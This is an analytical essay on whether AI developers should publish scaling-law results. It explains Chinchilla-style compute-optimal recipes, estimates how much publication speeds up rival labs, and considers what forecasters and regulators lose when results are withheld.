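# Whether to Publish, Withhold or Confide AI Scaling Results

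## What a scaling result contains and why its release is disputed

A scaling result is a finding about how an AI model's performance changes as developers increase its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Companies that build large models depend on such findings because they can usually afford only one attempt at a very large training run and need to predict roughly what it will produce. People in the field disagree about whether companies should publish them. Publishing a scaling result can help a competitor build a stronger model sooner, which is harmful if AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. But if companies keep these results secret, forecasters, regulators and safety researchers may get no warning of a jump in what models can do.

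Both worries appear in the literature on AI governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A government can more easily control computer chips, because it can count them and deny people access to them. A scaling result is like data and algorithms in this respect, since nobody can take it back once it is out. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) start from the other worry. They write that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so regulators need reporting requirements that let them see into the development of the most advanced models. OpenAI employees helped write both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between companies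 and their critics. Reporting to a government does not fully remove the first worry either. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of the oversight they propose.

### Training, compute and loss

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training sets their values. In the main stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages turn this base model into a usable assistant. One of them, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on tasks.

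Compute, in this context, means the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an estimate that has become common. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for every training token:

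C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting each next token of a test text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its loss is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, the same as for a blind guess among four tokens.

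On the loss scale, differences that matter can look tiny. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. On a collection of Wikipedia articles Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75, which convert to losses of about 1.97 and 2.05. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the same two models scored 67.6% and 60.0%. (The perplexity gap may flatter Chinchilla somewhat, the paper warns, because its larger training set had more chance of containing some of the test text.)

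*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss describes a model after pretraining only and does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work at OpenAI and is now chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

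### From a loss formula to a recipe

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to forecast the results of larger ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that such forecasts were possible. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%, as long as data and training time do not run short. Loss followed similar curves as data and compute increased.

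Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that covers size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that no amount of training can remove, because human text is never fully predictable; the fit put it at 1.69. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training on limited data, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B and the two exponents have no values that theory supplies, so researchers have to estimate them from experiments. The DeepMind fit gave A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those numbers the formula gives the following for DeepMind's two models, which used about the same compute:

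| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Cutting the model to a quarter of its size costs about 0.03, and the additional data brings back nearly three times as much.

A compute-optimal recipe is the split between size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given budget, and it follows from the formula. A fixed C fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. As N rises, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Gopher, the left side is about 0.018 and the right side about 0.070, so one percent more data would have lowered its loss about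 four times as much as one percent more parameters. Solving the same condition for every budget shows that the best N rises in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues put these exponents at 0.46 and 0.54.

They also tried two methods that do not need the formula. In one, they chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each and looked for the size with the lowest loss. This gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. In the other, they fixed the sizes, varied the length of training and got 0.50 for both. In practice, the results mean that a model twice as large should be trained on twice as much data, and at Chinchilla's scale the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

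Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data, whereas the DeepMind recipe calls for increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Most large models of the period, including Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3, were trained on about 300 billion tokens. By DeepMind's later estimate, they were much too large for their compute budgets.

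Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the learning-rate schedule, the plan that shrinks the parameter adjustments as training proceeds. The 2020 study used one schedule and one number of tokens for all its models. The loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the final loss of a run planned to end there, so shorter training looked less effective than it was. The earlier models were also much smaller, many below 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger scales. Other researchers have since added causes. Porian and colleagues reproduced both recipes by changing the schedule, a few other training settings and the choice of which parameters to count, according to *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025).

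In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues questioned the later recipe too. They tried to repeat its formula fit and challenged its confidence intervals, one of which runs only from 0.454 to 0.455. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that the recipe's 20 tokens per parameter is best only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model has reason to train a smaller one on far more data, because each answer then costs less to produce.

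### Four layers of a scaling result

Arguments about publishing "scaling results" often go wrong because the phrase covers four things that are useful to different people: the trend, the fitted law, the recipe, and the supporting experiments and data choices. A developer can release any of them without the others.

The trend is a chart of loss by date, which shows how good each successive base model was. Outsiders can use it to see whether progress is speeding up. When OpenAI released such a chart in November 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same chart as evidence against the idea that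 pretraining had plateaued. Loss by date alone cannot show whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods, but it does show rivals how far ahead or behind they are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Kaplan wrote in reply, "Labs rarely share this kind of data."

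The fitted law gives loss as a function of compute, so an outside forecaster who knows that a company is about to use ten times as much compute on its next model can estimate that model's loss before it exists. If the actual loss is far below the curve, something other than compute has changed, and a regulator would want to know what. A competitor can compare its own curve with the published one to see how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss, though the comparison doesn't show what it is doing wrong.

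Anyone with enough chips can follow the 2022 recipe without repeating the 400 training runs behind it, so a recipe is more useful to a competitor than a curve. Overseers get less from it, mainly an idea of how large the next models will be and how much data they will need. A model with a trillion parameters, for instance, would need about 21 trillion tokens. Published recipes can also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the rush to ever larger models to the 2020 paper, so for about two years openness helped spread an inefficient way of using compute, though it also let others find the mistake.

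A scaling law rests on the training runs, their settings, the code for fitting the curves and the choice of data. DeepMind's paper disclosed a fair amount of this. It gave the mixture of its training set (45% from a large collection of web pages, 30% from books, the rest from news, code and other sources) and reported that changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, had improved results. Competitors can use such details directly, but critics also need them to check the law. Even with these disclosures, *Chinchilla Scaling* had to work from a partial reconstruction of DeepMind's data.

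This last layer is often missing even from the open literature. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied the analysis code and 17 supplied the measured scores or the trained models. The numbers in a scaling law depend on the quality of the data, the design of the model and how researchers count parameters. A law or recipe on its own may therefore mislead a rival whose data and methods differ, and the rival may have to repeat some of the experiments. This makes publishing the upper layers somewhat less risky, but it also makes them weaker evidence, since a regulator who has only the curve must take the company's word for how it was produced.

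### The GPT-4 report

Both sides of the dispute meet in a single document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out in March 2023 together with the model, and much of its technical content is about prediction. The company had trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, using up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a simple law to their losses:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

The constant c corresponds to E in the DeepMind formula. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results. For the test text, it used internal code that it kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

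OpenAI then tried to forecast the share of HumanEval programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, which is closer to a measure of ability than loss is and easier to interpret. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training had finished, using results from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Most of the predictions held up well, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Smooth loss curves did not guarantee smooth or predictable changes in ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

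OpenAI said that accurately predicting future capabilities is "important for safety". It planned to register forecasts before its large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

The same report withheld most of what an outsider would need to make such forecasts. It gave no model size, training compute or hardware, and almost nothing about the data or the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In terms of the four layers, the report included the shape of the fitted law but left out the recipe and nearly all of the supporting detail. The text gives no values for the law's constants a, b and c, and the chart sets GPT-4's own compute at 1, so a reader can see that the curve fits but cannot use it to predict the result of training with, say, 10^25 operations.

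It is not entirely clear how the omissions were supposed to serve safety, because the report cites competition and safety together and never weighs them separately. OpenAI comes closest to explaining in the system card, the part of the document on risks, where it describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between developers will lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. When the company asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce that risk, they favoured delaying the model's release by another six months and announcing it more quietly. The same reasoning applies readily to a training recipe, but the forecasters' answers concern a product's release and publicity, and don't show how much difference publishing the number of parameters would have made.

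Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research openly in the past, Silicon Republic reported. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic, Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who said the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Vice called GPT-4 OpenAI's most secretive release up to then.

The report did outline a compromise between the two positions. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It named no recipients, set no date and did not promise to make the advice public. There appears to be no public account of whether this happened, who the third parties were or what they advised. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in a transparency index from the university's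 Center for Research on Foundation Models, still listed GPT-4's data size and training compute as undisclosed in May 2024, fourteen months after the report. It also found no outside access to the training data. However, the index mostly scores what companies make public, so OpenAI could have briefed third parties confidentially on compute or methods without affecting its score.

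## Estimating how far publication would speed up other developers

OpenAI named acceleration among the risks when it released GPT-4, but it didn't estimate how much sooner others would have built a comparable model had they known its size and training compute. A rough estimate is possible, based on how much compute the result saves, how many rivals don't have it yet, and how long they would take to find it themselves.

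### How a published result saves time

Publication most directly saves other developers compute. A developer that learns a better training recipe can reach the same loss with fewer operations, or a lower loss with the chips it already has. Researchers measure this as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase its compute to match the improvement without using it. A gain of 2 is equivalent to doubling the developer's compute.

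A result also shows other developers which direction works, and a single sentence may be enough to do that. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a small head-to-head test. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the recommended model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 recipe and about 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two runs together used about 0.35% of the compute that went into Gopher. A rival who had heard only that smaller models with more data do better could have confirmed it with equally little compute. Finding the exact ratio takes more runs, but in one of DeepMind's methods even the largest run used only about half a percent of Gopher's compute. In 2021, other large developers lacked mainly a reason to investigate the question.

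Finally, a published scaling curve could bring money into the field, even if it contained no technique that anyone could copy. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that scaling laws "de-risk" investment. A company that can predict loss from compute knows roughly what a model will cost before building it. If a valuable product also improves smoothly as loss falls, the company can estimate the return as well. Managers then find it easier to approve spending on a large model, because it looks more like engineering than speculative research.

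Ganguli and colleagues point to what happened after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. About a year later, AI21 Labs in Israel, Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, Naver in Korea, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia announced similar models, with between 100 and 530 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues take this burst of announcements as a sign that developers had strong economic incentives to build such models and gained prestige by announcing them. That seems right, but the evidence doesn't separate the influence of the 2020 scaling law from that of GPT-3 itself, which also impressed people unfamiliar with scaling research.

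Nobody has estimated how many months publication would save other developers, and the effect has probably weakened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. Companies that spend on this scale no longer need a scaling curve to convince them that scaling works, though one that showed a sudden speed-up or a plateau might still change their plans.

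### What the Chinchilla recipe was worth

The recipe that DeepMind published in March 2022 is a good test case because the loss formula puts a number on the saving. Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. Suppose a rival had never heard of the new recipe and tried to match Chinchilla by enlarging Gopher while keeping its ratio. If the rival multiplies both the size and the data by s, compute rises by s², and the rival needs

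0.052/s^0.34 + 0.251/s^0.28 = 0.247

The left side is the enlarged Gopher's loss from limited size and limited data, and the right side is Chinchilla's. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels. Solving gives s ≈ 2.04, or a model with about 570 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens. That run would take 4.2 times Gopher's compute. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, so the run would take 3.6 times Chinchilla's compute.

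These figures use DeepMind's published coefficients, which were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch AI's replication attempt, found two causes. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. Epoch AI's own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. Under this fit, Gopher's shortage of data raises its loss only about half as much as under DeepMind's coefficients, so the recipe that corrects the shortage brings a smaller benefit.

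| Coefficients | Compute needed at Gopher's ratio, relative to Gopher | Relative to Chinchilla | Equivalent months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 4.2× | 3.6× | 9.5 to 10.6 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 3.5× | 3.0× | 8.2 to 9.4 |
| Epoch AI's corrected fit | 2.3× | 2.0× | 5.1 to 6.3 |

The last column converts each gain into time, using the growth rate of fivefold a year:

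months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(5)

On the corrected fit, a developer without the recipe would have had to wait about half a year for growth in compute to make up for it. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for that growth, so a 2.3-fold gain would take between 5.6 and 7.3 months to match. Differences between developers matter more than this uncertainty. A developer whose compute grows only 2.5-fold a year would need 11 months to match the same gain, so a recipe saves more time for a rival that has trouble getting chips.

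The corrected fit deserves more trust than the original because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The original coefficients imply about 70. A later re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), confirmed the recipe under various changes to the original analysis. So a rival would have done well to copy the simple ratio, but would have used too much data by solving the printed formula. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to existing models and to some they trained themselves, and found that the fitted law was easily changed by ordinary choices of method, which is a more general reason to prefer the rough rule.

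Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach a similar figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led study. They estimate that moving from the 2020 recipe to DeepMind's was worth a factor of 3.7 at the compute levels of notable models in 2023. They take DeepMind's law as correct and assume that developers had followed the 2020 recipe, which outsiders can't check for many models. In their analysis, the two recipes perform about equally well at the small budgets that the 2020 researchers tested, and the gap widens as budgets grow. A university group with a few dozen chips would therefore have gained almost nothing from the change.

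The gain also depends on how poorly the rival had chosen its ratio of training tokens to parameters. Under the corrected fit, a developer using 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of GPT-3's compute. The figure is about half for Gopher and about a third for Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters trained on only 270 billion tokens.

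### Who would have found it anyway

The recipe's gross value is half a year. Publishing it would not speed up a rival that already knows the result, and would only slightly speed up one that would have found it the next month.

In 2022 most rivals probably didn't know the better ratio of parameters to training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token), built by Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia. None was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. Some of these companies may have discovered the better ratio privately and not yet used it in an announced model, but there is no public sign of it. When the Hoffmann paper appeared, the 2020 recipe had been public for 26 months. That is the best available measurement of how long a mistake of this kind can last, although far fewer organisations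 could afford the experiments then than now.

Other developers quickly confirmed DeepMind's result once it was public. *Chinchilla Scaling* mentions a 2023 paper from Google and a 2024 paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both of which found that size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Both groups knew DeepMind's result when they started, so their papers are replications and provide little evidence of how soon anyone would have found it unaided. DeepSeek's researchers also found that a developer with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter. Developers in several countries now publish scaling results, so an American company that withholds one may see a Chinese competitor publish it.

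The spread of GPT-3 shows that published settings are a small part of what other developers need to build a similar model. OpenAI published the model's design and most of its training settings in 2020 but withheld the code and the trained parameters, known as weights. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer research group, set out to build an open equivalent and copied many of the settings because it could not afford to search for its own at that scale. It started on the training code in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022. Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size, three months later. Even with the published settings, EleutherAI took over a year to write reliable code, prepare data and find enough chips. Large companies that already had these things also needed about a year, judging by the burst of announcements in 2021.

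Companies have since become more careful about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold some papers back for six months and to require several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The reported motive was commercial. The length of the embargo suggests how long DeepMind expects such a result to stay valuable, since a six-month delay makes sense only if much of the advantage falls within that time. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European startup warned that the rules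 would stifle innovation.

The newspaper learned of the policy from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, which shows that staff can carry secrets out of a company. The 2020 scaling-law paper had ten authors, nearly all at OpenAI. Two years later, five of them were among the Anthropic researchers who wrote *Predictability and Surprise*. Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla paper's four joint first authors, left DeepMind and co-founded the French developer Mistral in 2023. A company can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still know that a smaller model with more data worked better.

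Published documents can also reveal more than a developer intended. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, the Epoch AI team read the position and colour of each dot from the image file of a chart in DeepMind's paper. They used these to reconstruct the model size, compute and loss of about 240 training runs, with losses accurate to roughly 0.01. They also found the unrounded coefficients in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file. A company that wants to publish a curve but withhold the underlying data has to remove this information from its files first.

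The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, roughly indicates how long a lead lasts in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

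Other measures mostly give a longer lag than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards tests they can see, so the gap on private questions may be closer to the real difference in ability.

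These numbers compare finished models and release dates, so they measure rediscovery only indirectly. A developer can catch up by training on a stronger model's answers without learning how that model was built. Closed developers may also have had their best models for months before releasing them, as Raschka points out, so the true lag is probably longer. But the followers clearly have efficient methods. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi's estimated training compute is less than a tenth of GPT-5's. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot had either learned or worked out a good deal within six months. A reasonable range for the time until an ordinary 2026 result is rediscovered is four to ten months.

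### Which layer carries the value

The valuable part of Chinchilla was the ratio of training tokens to model size, which anyone who knew both numbers could calculate. A developer that wants to protect a result like this has to keep both numbers out of its model descriptions, and even then a former employee who remembers the ratio could reveal it.

Recent work suggests that most of the value now lies in choosing and preparing training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tries to separate the contributions of data and models to progress from 2019 to 2025. For each year, Patel and Han picked a published model recipe and a public body of training text to represent the state of open knowledge. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and other parts of the design. The data ran from OpenWebText,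 about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to large crawls such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han combined recipes and data from different years and trained small models on budgets of up to 10^19 operations.

They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the training text varied and loss depends on the text. They repeated runs to reduce noise. At the largest budget, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better models raised it 3.7-fold. (The MIT estimate for the Chinchilla recipe is also 3.7-fold but measures something different.) At today's rate of compute growth, these gains equal about 18 months of growth from data and 10 from models. Spread evenly over the six years,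 the gain from data was about 1.5-fold a year, or three months of compute growth.

Another of their findings matters nearly as much for a decision about publication. A simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better data helped about equally whatever model recipe they used. A fitted scaling law may not carry over to a rival with a different design, but a good method for filtering web text probably would. Developers seem to guard their data methods accordingly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included its full data recipe, though fear of copyright claims may explain some of the secrecy.

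Patel and Han acknowledge that the small scale of their experiment is a serious limit. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, some fifty million times their largest budget. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully. But a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han also warn against reading the 3.7 as the whole value of work on models. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it onto more chips, and a measure of efficiency at a fixed small budget misses this. Finally, they tested only methods and data that were already public. It remains unknown how good the leading companies' private data is, and how much a rival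 would gain from learning how those companies made it.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied the other half of the question, without experiments on data. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to identify the sources of that gain. They removed modern components one at a time from a small transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current systems, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2. Because the gains overlapped, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

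They found the missing factor when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between about 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and about 352-fold at those of 2023 (for a transformer still following the 2020 recipe). Together with the Chinchilla recipe and the smaller changes, this accounts for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000. The total relies on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of 10^22 operations, and a small error in the slope of either line would change it a great deal. There is much better evidence that the advantage grew within the range they tested.

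The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find only modest gains from published changes to the transformer since its invention. They differ on data. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of at most 3 for data from earlier literature, but they measured progress by loss on a fixed text, and better data may show up more clearly in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress may have come from data quality and a handful of changes that help at large scale. It adds that different assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

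A routine improvement to the model is worth little to rivals, and a new architecture may be worth more than everything else combined, but the two can look alike in a small experiment. This makes it hard to decide what to release. Google published the transformer in 2017, when nobody could have measured a 352-fold advantage. Slashdot's excerpt of the Financial Times report quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The benefit of such a change grows with compute, so the largest developers gain most, and publishing it would mostly speed up the few companies closest to the frontier.

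### A working estimate

Publication moves a rival forward by some number of months, and the effect lasts until the rival would have found the result without help. Averaged over all rivals and over the year after release, the advance is

advance = h × p × t/12

Here h is the gain converted into months of compute growth, p is the share of rivals who lack the result, and t is the number of months they would need to rediscover it, capped at 12. Rivals should count in proportion to their compute, because a developer that can't afford a large run gains little from knowing how to plan one. The gains in the table below come from the evidence above, but the shares and rediscovery times are judgments that readers can replace with their own.

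| Result | Gain | h | p | t | Average advance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla recipe in 2022, low case | 2.0× | 5.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.3 months |
| Chinchilla recipe in 2022, high case | 3.6× | 9.5 | 1 | 12 | 9.5 months |
| A year's worth of data improvements in 2026, low case | 1.5× | 3.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 months |
| The same, high case | 1.5× | 3.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.1 months |
| A change as large as the transformer was in 2017 | 77× | 32 | 1 | 12 | 32 months |

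For Chinchilla, the low case is probably too low, because none of the announced models used the recipe and the older recipe had lasted 26 months. Using the corrected gain, four-fifths of rivals and a full year gives an advance of about four months. A comparable disclosure in 2026 would more likely bring rivals forward by two weeks to two months. As the last row shows, a single rare result can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones, so an average across many past papers is a poor guide to the next one. A bare trend of loss by date saves no compute, so its advance under the formula is zero. Any acceleration it causes has to come from investment or from the hint that something new is working.

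The formula leaves out that money effect. It also ignores the possibility that better models speed up research, which would make an early gain grow. For both reasons, it may understate the harm. Other simplifications bias it toward overstating the harm. Gains overlap, as the MIT ablations found, so the published figure for an improvement overstates what it would add for a rival that already has several others. A rival that has just started its main training run also can't use a new recipe until the next run, and by then it may have found the recipe independently.

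The least reliable input is p, because only the rivals know what they have already found. A company deciding whether to publish can see the models they announce and hear rumours from new employees, but both may be a year out of date or wrong. The inputs also affect one another. A large gain that is easy to test, like the Chinchilla ratio, draws more people to look for it once they suspect it exists, so they rediscover it sooner.

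Automated research may also soon make rediscovery faster. Patel and Han cite an observation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training on different versions of the data and comparing the results. If AI systems take over that work at several companies at once, t could fall from months to weeks for training data, the layer that now seems most valuable, and withholding a data recipe would delay other developers by correspondingly less.

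## Estimating what forecasters, regulators and safety researchers lose without the result

Keeping a scaling result secret also disadvantages forecasters, regulators and safety researchers, who have to act before a new model exists or before anyone outside the company has used it. Forecasters extrapolate from past models to future ones. Regulators choose a threshold above which developers must report or test a model, or a date by which safeguards must be in place. Safety researchers have to pick a generation of models to prepare for, because a method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. All three groups can make do with public benchmarks and outside estimates of compute, so they lose only the information those sources don't provide.

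### What public data misses

Forecasters may lose less than one would expect without compute figures. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting how the best models will score on benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older of 38 models from a public leaderboard and tested it on the newer ones. The most accurate method used no compute figures. It predicted a general capability score from the release date, and then the benchmark result from that score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using training compute instead of the date raised the error to 10.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date works well because it reflects improvements in how models are built as well as increases in compute.

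But a forecast from dates assumes that progress continues at its old pace, so it fails when the pace changes. Nobody could have worked out from dates alone that OpenAI's loss had begun to fall much faster in early 2026. The test is also weak evidence about longer forecasts, since some of its windows covered only two months.

Public scores also come late. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo (2025) guesses that a company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. If he is right, a forecaster extrapolating from announced models starts that far behind what companies already have.

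Regulators need a number they can check before a model exists, and training compute is one of the few available. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, an executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

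A fixed threshold ages because developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose a regulator chooses 10^25 operations because models of that size have just begun to show an ability that worries it. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed for the same ability after t years is

10^25 / g^t

The MIT team tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which averages about 2.5-fold a year. The table compares that rate with one twice as high.

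| Years after the regulator sets the line | Compute needed if g = 2.5 | Compute needed if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The compute needed for the ability falls to a tenth of the original amount in 30 months at the lower rate and in 17 months at the higher rate. If the higher rate holds, a regulator that knew only the historical average and planned to revise its threshold after a tenfold fall would be 13 months late. The largest developers' models would still exceed the threshold, since Grok 4's training used about fifty times the European limit. The models that fall below it would come from smaller developers with efficient methods.

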